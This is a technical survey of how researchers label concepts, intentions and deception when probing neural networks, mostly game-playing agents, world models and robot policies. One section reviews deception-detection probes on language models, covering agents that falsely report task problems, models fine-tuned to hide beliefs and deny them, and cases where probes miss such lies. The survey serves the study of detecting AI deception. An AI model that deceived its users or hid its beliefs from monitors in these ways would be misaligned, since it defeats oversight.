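# Labelling intentions, goals and deception for probes in agents without language

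## How text datasets define concepts for probes, and what agents without language lack

Probing shows what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. As the input passes through the network's layers, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for many inputs and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them, without changing the network. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new inputs, the activations contain information about it.

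To train a probe, someone has to label each input according to whether the property holds. This is comparatively easy for language models, because their inputs are sentences, and anyone can write a true sentence and a false one. An agent without language is a trained system that acts and whose inputs, outputs and training data contain no natural language, so it has no sentences to label. Examples include board-game networks, which take a position and return a move or an estimate of who is winning, and robot controllers that learned only from recorded movements and turn camera images and joint angles into motor commands. World models, which learn to predict how an environment will develop and often serve as the planning part of an agent, also count as agents without language when their data consist of frames and actions. A vision-language-action model is a borderline case, because it is a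 robot controller that also takes a written instruction.

### From activations to a direction

Write h for the activations of one layer on one input, a vector of d numbers, and y for the label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The most common probe is logistic regression, which turns h into a probability:

p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is a single number, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

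−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the labelled examples and grows whenever the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights. A simpler probe needs no optimisation at all. It subtracts the mean activation of the examples without the concept from the mean activation of the examples with it:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe then scores a new activation h as v·h, with a threshold halfway between the two means. Either way, the result is a direction in activation space.

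As an invented example, a chess network has a layer of only two numbers, and a researcher has labelled four positions for whether the side to move is in check. The two check positions have activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 3). The other two have activations (1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means, v = (3, 2), is the probe's direction, and an activation's score is its dot product with v. The threshold is 11.5, the score of the midpoint between the means, (2.5, 2). The check positions score 13 and 23 and the others score 3 and 7, so the probe classifies all four correctly. Logistic regression with a strong penalty finds nearly the same direction. With a very weak penalty it turns towards (1, 0), because the closest points from the two groups, (3, 2) and (1, 2), differ only in the first number.

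Suppose that in both check positions the side to move has also lost its queen, and that in the other two it still has it. Labelling the positions for "queen lost" instead of "check" gives every position the same y, so the means and v stay the same too. Logistic regression has the same problem, because its loss depends only on the activations and the labels. The probe is a check probe only because the researcher called it one, and adding more positions where the two labels match would not change that.

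Adding examples that have only one of the two properties does change the direction. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for check without a queen, (4, 1) for check with a queen, (1, 3) for no check without a queen and (1, 1) for no check with a queen. With equally many examples of each, the contrast for check is (3, 0) and the contrast for the lost queen is (0, 2). The earlier direction, (3, 2), was the sum of these two contrasts.

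Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, build a partial safeguard of this sort into the formula. They gave a language-model agent tasks with a broken tool or a missing file and labelled each run honest or deceptive according to whether the agent truthfully reported the problem. They then took the difference of means inside each of the task types C and averaged the differences:

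v = (1/|C|) Σ_c (mean of honest runs of type c − mean of deceptive runs of type c)

Differences in how often deception occurs across task types no longer affect v, but a property that accompanies deception within every type still does.

### Deception as a pair of texts

A contrastive dataset consists of examples in matched groups that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept of interest. Such a dataset can use very little text, as in the deception probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training pairs. The researchers write a simple factual statement as the model's reply, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the". The instruction before it tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and the two versions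 differ only in that word. A logistic regression learns to tell from the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) which instruction the model received. It skips the last five tokens so that it cannot rely on whether the finished statement is true. The dataset therefore defines "deceptive" only by the presence of that word in the instruction, and researchers can only hope that the probe generalises to other cases of deception.

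Natarajan and colleagues recount that in earlier tests the probe reached a ROC AUC above 0.96 on test sets such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance. (ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) In their own tests on the open model Gemma 2 9B, the same method averaged only 0.689 over ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 where the model lied in a game that told it to, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions where the model was pressured to misstate facts it knew.

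Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that such probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. The results fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the probe tracked some other effect of the instruction, such as playing a part. Probes trained directly on examples from a test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations contained the distinction, and the general-purpose training pairs had picked out a different direction.

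Two further studies from 2026 narrow the claim. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the original experiment and traced part of its success to the alarm threshold. The released code had set the threshold from individual tokens, although the probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. They then fine-tuned language models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.85 for lies requested by a prompt and 0.52 for these trained lies. Its ROC AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that some signal survived and that the threshold was again part of the problem.

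*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that probes can learn an unintended property along with the intended one. Three models answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Goldowsky-Dill probe separated true from false answers with a ROC AUC of 0.862 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.438 when both followed the persona prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it, and all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5. Those probes had apparently learned compliance along with truth, because the two went together in their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues applied the remedy from the chess example by adding training questions on which the instruction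 demands the false answer. Their new probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona prompt. It also scored perfectly on the formatting test, although they had designed its training data to address that confusion.

How well any single probe generalises remains doubtful. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite a finding from the benchmark Liars' Bench that existing detectors systematically fail on some types of lie, especially those that cannot be identified from the transcript alone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether the labels in such tests mark deception at all.

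### What text supplies

Even so, researchers could find these faults and partly repair them because the material was text. The concept already had a name in language, which the experimenter could write into the instruction. Matched pairs also took little effort to make. Natarajan and colleagues had a language model write 57 further pairs of instructions, 23 of them based on a taxonomy of deception that includes bluffs, white lies and concealment.

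Negation is a third resource. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth but leaves nearly every other word in place, so negated statements can reveal that a probe has learned topics or typical phrasings instead of truth. Natarajan and colleagues mention earlier work in which truth probes misclassified the negations of statements in their training data. Statements can also be checked against the facts, which is how *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labels the behaviour of language-model agents. A second model extracts the claims in the agent's report to its user, compares them with the log of what the agent observed and did, and marks a falsification where an explicit claim contradicts the log. Each of the 477 tasks also has a version without the pressure that might tempt an agent to mislead.

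The three kinds of agent without language lack these resources to different degrees.

| | Name for the concept | Cheap matched pairs | Negation | Statements to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-game network | Only for what the rules define, such as check | Yes for the board, by moving or removing a piece | No | No, apart from an estimate of who is winning |
| Robot controller trained only on movements | No | Only with a simulator; otherwise each pair costs a physical run | No | No |
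| World model | No | Partly, by changing the starting frame or the action | No | Partly: its predictions can turn out wrong |

Probes for facts about a chessboard lose little without text, because the rules determine whether a king is in check and a few lines of code can label a million positions. But no rule determines whether a network is preparing a sacrifice, and an experimenter can't ask the network to prepare one and compare its activations with and without the request. Pairs of boards that differ in one feature are also harder to control than pairs of sentences, since removing a queen changes the legal moves and usually the likely winner. Of the systems without language, a world model comes closest to making statements, because its output is a forecast that can be checked against what happens. The forecast isn't addressed to anyone, though, so an error in it can't count as a lie.

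### Decoded, represented and used

Even with good labels, a probe's accuracy is direct evidence only that a concept can be decoded, not that the agent represents or uses it. A concept can be decoded from a layer if some probe predicts it well on examples it was not trained on. The agent represents the concept if its own processing has made the concept explicit in the activations, so that the probe does not have to compute it. The agent uses the concept if its behaviour depends on that representation.

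For an agent whose input contains the whole state, decoding is close to trivial. The activations h are a function of the input x, so anything a probe computes from h can also be computed from x. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) codes a chess position as 768 bits, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. One of those bits records whether White's queen is on its starting square, and adding up 64 of them shows whether White has a queen at all. A linear probe on the input bits gets both right every time, so a perfect score on the network's activations would not show what the network had learned.

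This is why researchers use a raw-input baseline, in which they train the same probe on the agent's observation and see how much better it does on the activations. The chess concept "queen advantage", which holds when exactly one side has a queen, shows how activations can help. Consider four boards that are alike except for the queens. A linear probe on the raw board gives White's queen some weight a, Black's queen some weight b, and everything else a constant c. To classify the two boards with one queen correctly, it needs a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, hence a + b + 2c > 0. For the boards with no queen and with both queens, it needs c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, hence a + b + 2c < 0. These requirements contradict each other, so the probe can't get all four boards right. If a linear probe on the activations does, the layers before them must have combined the inputs nonlinearly. Random layers can sometimes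 do this too, so researchers often also probe an untrained copy of the network.

A probe can also miss information that is present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress the 768 bits describing a board into 32 numbers and then restore them, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became less accurate, although the restored board showed that the information was still there. A small neural network used as the probe tracked this information much better. Stronger probes can therefore help, but a strong probe may learn the task on its own.

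*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a linear probe softmax(Ah + b), which extends logistic regression to 45 classes. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random class that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model can't have learned these classes, so a probe can only predict them by memorising the class of each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second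 could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words.

This is harder to apply to a board game because full positions, unlike words, almost never recur. A random label would have to be attached to a part of the position that does recur, such as the squares of the two kings, which have a few thousand possible combinations.

The control task and the raw-input baseline are both needed because each can catch a problem the other misses. A probe that computes a simple function of the board, such as the number of queens, passes the control task because it memorises nothing. Only a comparison with the bare board shows that the probe is doing this. The baseline can miss a layer that merely makes recurring items easier to tell apart. Hewitt and Liang found a case like this when they compared two layers of ELMo. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second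 gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suspect the first layer was more accurate because it made each word easier to identify.

To test whether an agent also uses a concept, researchers usually make a causal intervention, changing the activations along the probe's direction and watching the behaviour. Pálsson and Björnsson used a slower method, retraining the evaluation network of the chess program Stockfish six times. Each time they left out all positions that showed one concept, then had the retrained version play 9,000 games against the regular one. The program lost 31.6 points of Elo rating when trained without queen advantage, 21.7 without the bishop pair, and 10.0 without the knight pair. Leaving out positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept they had invented to be useless, lowered the rating by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

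Probes on the regular network decoded the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, although one had twice the playing value of the other. Probes decoded the less important concepts about as well in networks trained without them. Across the six concepts, linear-probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with playing value. The best predictor of playing value, with a correlation of 0.92, was how much a neural-network probe's accuracy dropped from the regular network to the one trained without the concept. Six concepts are few for a correlation, and removing positions from training may remove other knowledge along with the target concept, as Pálsson and Björnsson point out.

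## Labelling the state of the world from rules, simulators and human comments

The easiest concepts to label are facts about the environment. Let s be the complete state of the environment. In chess, this is the position of every piece plus a few facts such as whose turn it is. In a robot simulator, it is the position, angle and speed of every object. A concept is this kind of fact if its label y depends only on the state, so that y = f(s) for some function f. Once someone has written f as code, labelling another state takes almost no effort.

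When an agent receives the whole state as input, recovering that state with a probe proves little, which is why the raw-input baseline matters so much in board games. A probe can show more when the agent sees only a camera image, because the simulator stores the exact position of a cube but the agent has to work it out from pixels.

### Game-playing agents from 2019 to 2022

In 2019 Max Jaderberg and colleagues probed agents that had learned to play Capture the Flag in a three-dimensional video game. The labels were answers to many yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag.

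In 2021, Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They took many of their labels from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Before Stockfish used a neural network, it evaluated positions with formulas that people had written, with separate terms for matters such as material (the pieces each side has left) and the safety of the king. The formulas give a number for each term, and a probe can be trained to predict that number from AlphaZero's activations. According to Pálsson and Björnsson's summary, the network represented many of these human concepts. Material appeared early in training, and subtler concepts came later.

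An engine's term is only one definition of the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson found in earlier work that Stockfish's newer neural network evaluates king safety differently from the handwritten formula. A poor probe score for king safety could therefore mean that a network does not account for it, or that the network evaluates it in a different and perhaps better way.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero agent for the board game Hex and built their labelled examples from scratch. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. Pieces never move or leave the board. Lovering and colleagues used nine patterns that players know to be useful. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour that either of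 two empty cells would connect. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the owner can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

They generated 2,500 boards for each pattern. In the positive examples, code placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. The negative examples had the same numbers of pieces, but the code scattered those belonging to the pattern. This is about as close as a board game comes to a contrastive pair of sentences, and it stops a probe from succeeding by counting pieces. A probe could still do well by detecting friendly pieces at close range, because the pieces of a real bridge are always near each other and scattered pieces usually aren't. Patterns with one piece a single cell out of place would make harder negatives.

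As a control, Lovering and colleagues moved the content of every cell to another cell, using the same random rearrangement for all boards, and trained new probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. The scrambled boards hold the same information but no longer mean anything in Hex. Scrambling makes no difference to a linear probe on the bare board, because the probe can rearrange its weights to match. If P is the rearrangement, then w·(Px) = (Pᵀw)·x. Any gap in accuracy between real and scrambled boards must therefore come from what the network's layers do with a meaningful board. The gap was large for patterns already joined to the board's edges, where using the pattern wins the game at once, and slightly smaller for isolated patterns. Probes were most accurate in the middle layers for isolated patterns and in the final layers for joined ones.

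Because a probe can't show that the agent uses a pattern, Lovering and colleagues added behavioural tests. For each pattern, they built 100 boards on which the agent would win if it answered the opponent's moves as the pattern requires and lose otherwise. With a bridge, for instance, White plays into one of the two cells and Black has to take the other. For dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them, the agent passed if it left them empty for the rest of a game against itself. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help their owner. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations, and it passed these tests earlier in training with the search than with the network alone.

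Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass their tests for helpful patterns with a general policy of blocking the opponent's chain, because the opponent is about to win on every board in those tests. They also did not check whether the agent misplays a pattern on the same boards where the probe fails to find it.

### Rules and comments in Go

These labels all depend on someone being able to write a rule. That is hard or impossible for many Go terms, such as sente, which loosely means having the initiative. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, tried to get labels for such concepts from written comments on games. They used 9,524 games on full-sized boards from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move until 2016. The games had 458,182 comments, typically about 14 words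 long. The networks they probed were not trained on any of this text.

They labelled the positions in two ways. First, they wrote rules for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. For example, they counted four stones of the same colour in a row as a wall. They admit that such definitions may not match what players mean. Second, they took the 30 most common Go terms in the comments and labelled a position 1 for a term if its comment contained that term. They used 60 words that aren't Go terms as controls.

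One of the two networks learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a decent amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger open-source program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned from the results of its own games. Tomlin and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for every label on every layer, including the bare board, and reported the best layer's score.

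Labels from rules gave an average ROC AUC of 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo. Labels from comments gave 0.68 and 0.70. Part of this gap could come from the concepts, since the rules cover only simple patterns. But three of those patterns also occur as words in the comments, and there they score far below the average for rules:

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
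|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up (towards the centre of the board) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to noise in the comments. Reviewers discuss things that never happened in the game, and they often leave out eyes and threats to capture because everyone involved can see them.

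An invented example shows how much damage such omissions can do. Of 1,000 positions, 500 contain an eye. Reviewers mention it in 50 of these, and they also mention an eye in 10 of the 500 positions without one. The comments thus yield 60 positive labels, 50 of them correct. The 940 supposed negatives include 450 positions that do contain an eye. Now take a probe that recognises every eye without error. It gives a high score to 83% of the positives, but also to 48% of the negatives. For a probe with only two possible scores, ROC AUC is

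0.5 + (0.83 − 0.48) / 2 ≈ 0.68

A perfect eye detector would therefore score about the same as the average comment label in the Go study. The 10 false mentions lower the score somewhat, but most of the loss comes from labelling positions without a mention as negatives. If all 60 mentions had been correct, the score would still be only about 0.77.

A position whose comment doesn't mention a pattern should therefore count as unlabelled. But a probe also needs negative examples. A rule could identify positions without walls, but it could also identify those with walls, which would make the comments unnecessary. No rule exists for sente, so confirming negatives would require a person to look at each position and judge whether sente is present.

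A label from a rule is always right by the rule's own definition, but each rule takes work to write and many concepts have no rule. Comments cover any concept that reviewers have a word for, but the labels are much less reliable. Ambiguous words make the labels even less reliable, which is probably why "up" scored so close to guessing.

Comment labels can also make a probe look better than it is. A probe could detect the opening just from the small number of stones on the board. The control word "opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89, well above "wall", probably because it tends to accompany certain Go concepts. Across all the words, though, Go terms were clearly easier to predict than control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

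Rule-labelled patterns were easiest to read from the early layers of both networks, and comment words from the later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers hold abstractions similar to those in the comments. The difference may also arise because reviewers mention patterns selectively. A reviewer will comment on a cut that kills a large group but may not mention a harmless one, and the network needs more processing to tell the two apart than to find the cut.

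### Positions and speeds in world models

Simulators remove much of this difficulty for physical quantities, because the program that generates the images already stores the values. Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the following ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. For 10,000 frames per game, Zhang read the positions of the ball and paddles, and in Breakout also the score, from the emulated console's memory.

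These labels are numbers, so the probes were regressions, with R² as the measure:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does worse than guessing the mean has an R² below 0. In Breakout, linear probes found the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. Linear probes on raw pixels scored −1.31, so this position was far easier to read from either model than from the pixels. The vertical position was much harder to read, with scores of 0.58 in IRIS and 0.57 in DIAMOND, and using small neural networks as probes raised these only to 0.59 and 0.63. In Pong, which has no bricks and fewer objects, probes on both models scored at least 0.95 for the ball.

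Probes on the models predicted Breakout's score and paddle position with an R² above 0.99. But a linear probe on the raw pixels did just as well, so these two results give no evidence about what the models had learned.

Zhang also intervened on IRIS by shifting its representations along the probe directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted symbols more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it reflects only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball appeared further to the right when the shift pointed right. Large enough shifts along many unrelated directions would probably change the prediction too.

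Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a world model for simulated robot tasks using only camera images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a predictor uses that list and the robot's action to forecast the list for the next image. In one task a robot arm moves a cube, and the simulator supplies labels for the cube, the arm's joints and the end-effector (the robot's hand). Maes and colleagues compared their model with DINO-WM, whose image encoder was pretrained on about 124 million images. The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values for some of these quantities. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis.

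| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear probe | LeWorldModel, neural-network probe | DINO-WM, linear probe | DINO-WM, neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| End-effector position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Joint position | 0.706 | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.870 |
| Joint velocity | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.763 | 0.852 |
| End-effector yaw | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |
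| Cube yaw | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.304 |

Probes can easily read position from LeWorldModel, but not velocity. This is expected, since its encoder processes one image at a time and a still image contains no motion. DINO-WM's velocity figure of 0.763 is therefore surprising. Maes and colleagues attribute it to the richer visual knowledge from DINO-WM's earlier training. Even so, the probe presumably guesses the velocity from the arm's pose, because the program that collected the data tends to make similar movements from similar poses. If so, the probe would do worse on an arm that moved differently.

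Probes could not read the cube's yaw well from any of the models. Maes and colleagues conclude that compact representations capture fine detail about rotation poorly. The label may be part of the problem. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so several yaw values can belong to the same image. Angles are also hard for a linear probe to predict, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same orientation but far apart as numbers. In another task, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block that looks different at every angle, a linear probe on LeWorldModel reached 0.902 for the block's angle and a neural-network probe reached 0.990.

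### Robot policies and task progress

On a physical robot nobody can look up the state in memory. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used a label that needs only a clock. They took recordings of successful runs and labelled time step t of a run that lasted T steps with the share of time remaining:

ζ = 1 − t/T

The label falls from 1 at the start of a run to 0 at the end and needs no human annotation. It measures progress only if the robot advances at a steady pace, since a robot that waits for the first half of a run still gets the label 0.5 at the midpoint. Unlike the other labels here, it is available only after the run is over.

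The probed policy, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, but the progress label would work just as well for an agent without language. In simulation, a linear probe predicted progress on successful runs with an R² of 0.83. The same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying π0.5, reached 0.69, which suggests that training on robot actions made progress easier to read.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then used the probe as an alarm. If μ is the average length of a successful run, a robot on schedule should have 1 − t/μ of the task left at step t, and the alarm goes off when the probe's estimate exceeds this by a set amount. In simulation, this gap separated failed runs from successful ones with a ROC AUC of 0.909, although they had trained the probe without any failed runs. But to score individual moments, they had to mark by hand where each failed run went wrong.

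On a real robot, the results depended on the task. For stacking blocks, the alarm distinguished moments after a failure from normal moments with a ROC AUC of 0.87. For pouring coffee beans without spilling any, it scored 0.26, far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spills are a matter of chance and that the spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. This can't fully explain the low score, because probes trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on pouring.

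Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, also used a simulator, but to label the outcomes of actions the robot might have taken, which no recording can provide. Their policy, OpenVLA-OFT, is another vision-language-action model, and its task was to put two mugs on two plates. They collected 788 states and recorded where the mugs were in each. At 404 of these states, they also tried 32 different short sequences of actions and recorded where the mugs ended up each time, which gave each of these states 32 outcome labels.

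Linear probes read the current mug coordinates with an R² between 0.58 and 0.97, and the heights were the easiest. They were much less useful for the position after the robot had acted. For the heights of the two mugs, R² fell from 0.96 and 0.97 to 0.64 and 0.62. Jeong and colleagues therefore added a term for the action:

predicted value = z·a + z·(B q)

Here z is a compressed version of the activations, q is a numerical summary of the action sequence, and training finds the vector a and the matrix B. The first term estimates the present value, and the second estimates the change. The second term multiplies z by q, so the estimated effect of an action can depend on the state. With both terms, R² for the two heights rose to 0.95 and 0.96.

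### What the agent makes of the state

Even a perfect state label leaves open how the agent treats the fact it describes. To see what Stockfish's regular and retrained networks made of the pieces, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a simple formula to each network's evaluation E of a position:

E ≈ w_P ΔP + w_N ΔN + w_B ΔB + w_R ΔR + w_Q ΔQ

Each Δ is the difference between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, and its weight shows how much that type of piece counts in the network's evaluation. The network trained without positions in which only one side had two knights overvalued the second knight compared with the regular network. Probes had detected the knight pair about equally well in both networks, so the information was present in both but affected their evaluations differently.

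Maes and colleagues found a similar result on their simplest task, in which a dot has to move from one room to another through a door. A linear probe read the dot's position from LeWorldModel with a correlation of 0.996, against 0.824 for DINO-WM, yet planning with DINO-WM got the dot to its target more often.

Jeong and colleagues also tried to control their robot with the directions they had found. Pushing the activations along the direction that encodes the current height of the robot's hand should have raised the hand, but typically lowered it by about 4 millimetres. They then calculated a direction that accounts for how the policy turns activations into movements, and pushing along it raised the hand by about 10 millimetres.

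Labels computed from the state of the world are even less reliable for intentions. The function f takes only the board as input, so a Hex board with a bridge gets the same label whether the agent is about to complete the bridge or has turned its attention to the other side of the board.

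## Labelling intentions from what the agent does later

An intention is the course of action or outcome that an agent is currently set to bring about. Researchers usually label it from the agent's later behaviour, because the same board position can go with different intentions. They record a whole episode (one game, or one attempt at a task), then label each earlier moment with what the agent went on to do.

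A label for a fact about the world has the form y = f(s). If s_t and a_t are the state and the agent's action at step t of an episode that ends at step T, a label for an intention has the form

y_t = g(a_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, …, s_T)

The function g can be as simple as "the door the agent finally went through". Nobody has to put the intention into words or judge it by eye, so labelling takes almost no work once the episodes exist. But behaviour has other causes besides intentions, and g doesn't distinguish between them.

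### Forecasts and habits

Forecasting what an agent will do doesn't require access to its intentions. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) made such forecasts for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, using 44 game events as labels for a player's intentions, such as taking an onion from the pile or delivering a dish. They trained separate networks to predict these events from observations, without access to the partner's activations, and used the predictions to pick a suitable strategy for cooperating with an unfamiliar partner. On average, this scored higher than training one agent to cooperate with every partner.

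A probe on an agent's own activations could succeed in the same way, by using information about the situation to predict what such an agent usually does next. An intention, unlike a forecast, helps to produce the behaviour, so changing the intention should change what the agent does.

Habits cause a different problem, because an agent that does the same thing in every episode is very easy to predict but makes no choice and so needs no representation of one. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, where they studied three simulated agents that had to spread out over three landmarks. The agents received more reward when every landmark had an agent close by and less when they collided. Each agent's input was 14 numbers describing its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and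 the other agents.

After training, Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps and labelled every step with the landmark that each agent covered at the end. They then trained a separate linear classifier for each of the 25 steps to predict these labels from an agent's activations, and tested the classifiers on a quarter of the episodes. In one training run, one agent ended on the third landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the three agents covered all the landmarks. A classifier that always predicted the third landmark for that agent would therefore have been almost perfect on those episodes without using the activations.

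To see how the agents would cope with a change, Matiisen and colleagues replaced two of them with simple programs that each went straight to a fixed landmark. The remaining agent covered the free landmark in 78% of episodes when it was the third, but in only 5% when it was the first and 2% when it was the second. An agent that intended to cover whichever landmark its partners left free would have switched to the first or second when necessary.

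They removed the fixed preferences by shuffling the order of the agents in every training episode, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner's usual choice. With these agents, classifiers on the first hidden layer were 50 to 70% accurate at predicting which landmarks the *other* agents would end up at, compared with 33% for guessing. An agent's own landmark was generally easier to predict. Classifiers on the raw observations and on the second hidden layer did worse, and the agent's actions gave almost no information about the others' landmarks. The network has no memory, so the first layer can only have made information in the current observation easier to read.

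Even so, these results don't settle whether the agents represented intentions or made forecasts. Accuracy was already above chance at the first step, when the others' positions would have been the main clue to where they were going. An agent could predict a good deal just by comparing distances. Matiisen and colleagues also did not change the activations to test whether the behaviour would change too.

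### Plans in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough study of this kind in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps, without an explicit world model to plan with. Its network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers for every square. The network runs through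 its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues labelled every square of the board with two concepts. The approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. The push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

In an invented corridor of six squares, numbered from left to right, the agent starts on square 1, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 5. The agent pushes the box to the target in three moves, and the episode ends. At the start, the push direction is "right" for squares 2, 3 and 4, because the box leaves each of them to the right. The approach direction for the same squares is "left", because the agent enters each of them from the left. All the other squares get "never" for both concepts. After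 the first push, square 2 also changes to "never", because nothing further will happen there. The labels therefore change with every move, and nobody can assign them until the episode is over.

For each concept and layer, a probe looks at the 32 numbers g for one square and computes a score for each class k:

l_k = w_k·g

It predicts the class with the highest score. With five classes, it has only 160 weights, so it can memorise little. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Because most squares are labelled "never", they measured performance by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for each class and then averages across classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. If 80% of the squares were labelled "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be right 80% of the time but have a macro F1 of only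 0.18.

The probes did far better on the activations than on the raw board. Using a 3 by 3 block of squares instead of one square helped very little on the activations but a lot on the raw board, which suggests that the network stores what it will do on a square at that square. The baseline is weak, though, because when a probe is given one square of the raw board, its input is only what that square holds, such as a wall or a box, while the activations for the same square already combine information from the surrounding board. A forecast computed from the whole board would also beat this baseline.

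An experiment by Bush and colleagues gives better evidence against a simple forecast. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks while nothing on the board changed. The probes' macro F1 rose over these ticks, so the activations came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely without any new information. When they drew the predicted directions as arrows, they saw several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

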